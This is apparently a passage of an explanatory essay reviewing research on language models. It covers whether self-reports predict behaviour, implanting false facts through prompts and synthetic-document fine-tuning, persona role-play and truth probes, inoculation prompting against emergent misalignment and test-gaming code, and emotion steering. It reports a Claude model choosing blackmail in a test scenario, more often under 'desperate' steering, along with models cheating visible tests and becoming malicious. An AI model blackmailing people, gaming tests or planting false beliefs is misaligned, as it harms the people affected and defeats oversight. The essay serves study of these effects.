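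Only about 24% of the relationships between self-reports and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all relationships, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the human direction 68% of the time and the largest Qwen model 82%, but only the Qwen result was reliably above chance. Training models to follow instructions had made their questionnaire answers much more consistent, but the answers were still a poor guide to their behavior.

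Persona prompts widened the gap. When the researchers prompted models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (a coefficient of 3.95, p < .001), but sycophancy, which they expected to rise with it, hardly changed (0.03, p = .67). The two coefficients may not be in the same units, but only the first is clearly different from zero. A demand effect would produce this pattern, because a prompt to be agreeable nearly supplies the answers to a questionnaire on agreeableness but doesn't mention moral dilemmas.

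The result is weaker evidence about conduct in general. An agreeable assistant might be warmer and more patient without giving way on a moral question, and traits may not go together in models as they do in people. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and since the larger ones did better, newer ones may do better still.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false facts about the world instead of new personalities. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). The researchers wanted to know how much such a fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, a property they call belief depth.

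Their simplest way of implanting a fact was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried editing the model's parameters one claim at a time, but this performed badly throughout. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision to turn down a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

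The tests of generality are similar to checking the distant implications that would show whether the employee had accepted "haste". For the cake, the researchers asked a model to write the software for a smart oven, which needs a baking temperature. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the fact, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Both the prompt and the documents affected the answers in all these tests, but less for absurd facts. So a few paragraphs in the context can influence conclusions several steps away without changing the parameters.

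The two methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the fact. They told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. One model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

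Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompted models don't genuinely believe the facts. That may be right, but a model backing down when challenged is weak evidence for this conclusion, as it was in the example of the employee and the golf. A prompted model has only the prompt to support the fact, and a later message contradicts the fact.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained it on ordinary statements and then applied it to the implanted falsehoods and the facts they replaced. After either prompting or document training, the probe classed most of the falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, though absurd falsehoods were again the exception.

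Stricter probes gave a different result. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, implanted facts included. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, whichever method had implanted them, and missed only the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. But a probe's ability to tell two kinds of statement apart doesn't show that the model disbelieves one of them. The researchers point out that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could have detected that.

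As long as nothing contradicted the prompt, the false fact guided the model's inferences on distantly related questions, and an ordinary probe classified it as true. But it did not hold up against argument. Many of the ways people briefly see a situation are similar, in that they shape inferences and seem true but give way when challenged.

### Fifteen historical characters

A persuasive prompt gives a model reasons to accept a claim, but a request to play a character does not. Asking for a restatement is more like asking for role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues studied role-play in the same Llama model and in a smaller one, Qwen 3 8B. They used personas of ten real historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five historical types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

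For each persona, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, which might be called period beliefs, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One of Darwin's period beliefs is that the aether exists. Since all the statements are false, a difference between the two sets can't be due to a difference in truth.

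The researchers induced each persona in four ways:

- **System prompt:** a description of the character, including how they speak and what they can't know.
- **Biographical examples:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never name the character.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers given in character.
- **Character training:** a longer process based on a short statement of the character's voice and outlook. The model learns to prefer answers that fit the statement to its own usual answers, and then trains on self-descriptions written in character.

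A Llama model told in its system prompt to play a character answered in character every time it was asked for its name, birthplace or occupation. Its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, scored 59 out of 100 for being in character. Persona fine-tuning raised that score to 86.8. Even with 32 biographical examples, the model identified itself as the character only half the time.

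To test whether the model believed what it said in character, the researchers wrote beliefs from the character's era into the model's side of the conversation, in the character's voice. They then used their two tests, the "Are you sure?" challenge and a question whose answer depends on the claim. The results below are for Llama and a comparison model trained on bad medical advice.

| How the researchers changed Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the claim | Reasoned consistently with it |
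|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training on bad medical advice | 56% | 82% |

Models given only a persona prompt defended period beliefs even less often than models with persona fine-tuning. Many fine-tuned models retracted the claim while staying in character, so they hadn't forgotten who they were playing. They resemble the second mother-in-law, who said "spontaneous" but kept her old view. Character training had a deeper effect. It also increased how often the Llama model denied modern truths its character couldn't have known, by 37.5 percentage points over the original model. Character training had less effect on the smaller Qwen model, which defended period beliefs 41.6% of the time and reasoned consistently 53.8% of the time.

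Some of the retractions may have been in character. The prompt for Darwin describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and the scoring counts only explicit defence, so a Darwin who replied that the experts might well be right would count as failing to defend his view. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the same fine-tuned models defended statements 64.9% of the time when the statements were true and the character would have accepted them.

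The last row of the table, for the model trained on bad medical advice, covers false claims on 13 subjects, from praise for dictators to simple facts, rather than period beliefs. Like training on insecure code, this training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. But the model also defended falsehoods on harmless subjects at high rates, so defending false claims doesn't show that it had adopted a malicious outlook in particular.

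### The trace that role-play leaves

The probe results were similar. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Persona fine-tuning raised the scores of Llama's period beliefs by only 0.05, while training on bad medical advice raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The figure for character training is 0.124, but it measures how much more the scores of period beliefs rose than those of matched falsehoods, and it comes from a different layer of the network, so the three numbers aren't strictly comparable.

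Role-play did affect the probe scores, though. A persona prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, but it lowered those of period beliefs least. At one layer of Llama they fell by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for the matched falsehoods. The researchers call this difference a protection gap. At the layer they used for their main comparison, the gap was 0.86 for persona prompts and 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas. These are raw scores, not fractions of the distance from false to true, and the period beliefs stayed on the false side. The model's behaviour showed a gap too. After persona fine-tuning, it defended 14.2% of period beliefs but only 0.5% of the matched falsehoods.

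When the model plays Darwin, it internally distinguishes falsehoods he would have believed from ones he would have found ridiculous, even though it readily gives up both.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the particular character. Llama's gap was 0.88 with 32 biographical examples about the character, 0.67 with facts about the other historical characters, and about a third of a point with plain encyclopaedia facts. Reading about almost anyone from the past seems to produce much of the effect in Llama. In Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a gap.

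The probe may also respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to whether it is true. After a page about Victorian science, a sentence about the aether fits better than a false claim that no Victorian ever made, and this alone might raise the aether sentence's score. To check whether the probe was merely detecting what the character would say, the researchers trained a second probe to separate period beliefs from matched falsehoods. The second probe relied on an almost unrelated pattern in the activations, so the first was probably not just detecting what the character would say, but it may still have been responding to coherence or likelihood. It helps that the first probe's scores were somewhat related to the model's behavior. After persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those that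 scored one standard deviation above.

Prompts reversed the probe's result for Slocum and colleagues but not here, though both studies used the same Llama model. The researchers read different layers and presented the statements differently, which could account for some of the difference. Slocum and colleagues' prompts also argued that a claim was true, while the prompts here told the model to be someone who believed it. The colleague faces a similar choice. He can tell the employee about the supervisor's afternoon, or he can ask her to talk for a minute like someone who thinks the man was busy. The second request would give her little reason to change her mind.

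If that explanation is right, a prompt's effect should depend a good deal on whether it only requests a different description ("Describe his reply as haste") or gives evidence for one ("He had two meetings and was late for both"). A study that used only the second kind of prompt could easily overestimate the effect of the first.

### Bad behaviour that somebody asked for

In research on inoculation prompting, a description does have lasting effects, because the model trains with the description in its prompt. Two groups published papers on the method under that name in 2025.

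In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Afterwards it tended to use both Spanish and capitals, even for unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they tested the model without that line, it answered in English, still often in capitals. When they trained it with a line about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

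Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the extra line makes the Spanish less surprising. Training on an example changes the parameters to make its words more probable in that context. For a word with probability p, the push on that word's score is 1 − p. To use invented numbers, if a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 after an English question, the push is 0.98. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so the model has little left to learn about Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising, and the model learns them.

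The same method works on worse behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure computer code, on answers that cheat at a task, and on odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each kind of training made the models more malicious in general. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example greatly reduced this malice when the models were tested without the line. A similar-looking line that didn't describe the bad behaviour had no such effect, so its meaning mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

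Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, wanted to teach models a useful skill without also teaching them a bad habit. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that cheated by returning the one value the visible test checked for. With ordinary instructions, the model learned to cheat. When the training instructions asked for code that would pass only that test, it cheated less afterwards and more of its solutions were correct. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. They also used this method to reduce toxicity in online arguments, agreement with wrong answers in maths, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

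If the explanation from surprise is right, the instructions that best bring out a habit before training should best protect against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two effects of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. The fifth case fits the explanation poorly, because the instructions protected the small Qwen model even though none of them had made it cheat before training. Perhaps the model learned to follow them during training. Small changes of wording could also matter for no obvious reason. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked well against sycophancy, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

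Inoculation trains a model under a description, which is quite different from asking it to restate something. The researchers, not the model, write the description, and they place it before examples of conduct. The training changes the model's parameters, and the effect remains after they remove the description, whereas a restatement has no effect once it is fully deleted. The descriptions are also of the model's own conduct, while "He was in a hurry" describes someone else.

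Suppose the employee's firm makes two groups of staff send curt emails for a month. One group gets no explanation, while the other is told every morning that this is an exercise in bad manners. The second group might well go back to writing politely the next month, while the first has picked up a habit, because the groups differed in what they thought they were doing. Inoculation results may have a similar explanation, but the model may instead have learned only to behave badly when a certain kind of line is in the prompt, without anything that corresponds to seeing its conduct as an exercise.

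### What brings the behaviour back

The bad behaviour returns under some prompts. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, describe the method as binding a trait to a label rather than deleting the trait, so they replace the English label with an artificial word that users can't type.

Prompts worded like the label often bring the trait back. But a model trained under "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also misbehaved when told "You write secure code", which shares hardly any wording with the label and seems to ask for the opposite. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way than wording to predict when the trait returns.

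The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five sets of bad advice under the "malicious, evil" line. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original line restored. The researchers then tried other prompts and recorded how much misbehaviour each one brought back.

For every prompt, they also recorded the model's hidden state (its activations at one layer) just before it began to answer, and measured how close this was to the average hidden state during the inoculated training. For comparison, they used a separate program to measure how close the prompt's text was in meaning to the original line. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how much of the behaviour returned. A value of 1 would mean that both ranked the prompts in the same order.

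| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The rows on capitals come from a second experiment, in which models had trained on capitalised answers in foreign languages under an instruction to capitalise. Text similarity could fail there because an instruction not to use capitals is worded much like the training instruction, while an instruction to write like a public announcement is not, even though announcements are often in capitals.

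Kwon and colleagues note that their results are correlational. A prompt might put the model into a similar state and also bring the behaviour back, without the state causing the behaviour. They also chose the layer at which hidden-state similarity predicted best, an advantage the text measure didn't have. Both models come from the same family.

Even so, the finding bears on what a description does to a model. Two prompts with different wording can lead to nearly the same internal state, and two similar prompts can lead to different ones. If "He was in a hurry" and "He was pressed for time" produced the same advice, this kind of measurement could show whether they also put the model in the same state. It could also show whether restating a message on request leaves the model in the same state as an unprompted view of that message would. Measuring similarity would still not identify what the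 state represents.

### Representations of emotion

The closest evidence on the mark of feeling and motivation comes from a 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of emotion concepts, such as desperation, calm and curiosity. They found 171, according to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026). These representations respond to the emotional character of a conversation and influence what the model does next.

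The researchers showed this influence by steering, or strengthening or weakening a chosen pattern in the activations while the model is working. In one test, set in an invented company, the model had the opportunity to blackmail someone and did so in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and weakened the "calm" pattern, the rate rose to 72%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

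When the researchers changed the representation directly, the model's behaviour changed with it. This is stronger evidence than a model's remark that it feels desperate, or than the probes, which only read the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues call the result "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything.

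Goldenberg and Gross think even this claim is too strong. They hold that an emotion does more than influence what someone says. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last for a while and then fade. They see nothing like this in the report on Claude. They suggest that a consistent internal pattern for "fear" looks more like knowledge of a concept than like being afraid, since brain studies have not found one stable pattern for each human emotion.

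The computation behind each word has a fixed structure, but it can still give different weight to different parts of the context, depending on what the context contains. So they seem too quick to conclude from the fixed structure that a model's attention can't narrow. Researchers could test whether steering a model towards desperation makes it neglect facts it would otherwise have used, for instance by checking which facts appear in its summaries.

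The more basic difficulty is telling whose emotion the model represents. A model has to keep track of other people's feelings to continue a story about them or to answer an upset user. When it reads that the employee spent weeks on her report and got three words back, a representation of hurt may well become active. The obvious interpretation is that the model is representing her hurt rather than any hurt of its own, just as a novelist can have a character's desperation in mind without feeling desperate.

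Zare reports that Claude has separate representations for the emotion of the present speaker and that of the other speaker. Claude is the present speaker when it answers, but the representations for the present speaker overlap with those that the researchers extracted from third-person stories. The model may therefore be using the same knowledge for a character in a story, for a user and for the assistant whose lines it is writing.

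Steering does not distinguish between these possibilities either. A novelist can make her hero more desperate, and so more likely to resort to blackmail, without becoming more desperate herself. Similarly, steering the model toward "desperate" could change what the assistant does because the model writes a more desperate assistant. On the view that only the character has beliefs and aims, the emotion would belong to the character if it belonged to anyone.

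Researchers could narrow this down by varying who has a reason to be desperate. In one version of the company scenario, the user would be about to lose her job while the assistant's work was going well. In another, the assistant would be about to fail at its task while the user was content. If the blackmail rate rose only in the second version, and only when the representation for the present speaker was active, the model would at least be treating the assistant's predicament differently from the user's. If the rate rose equally in both, the user's desperation would be affecting the assistant's conduct too.
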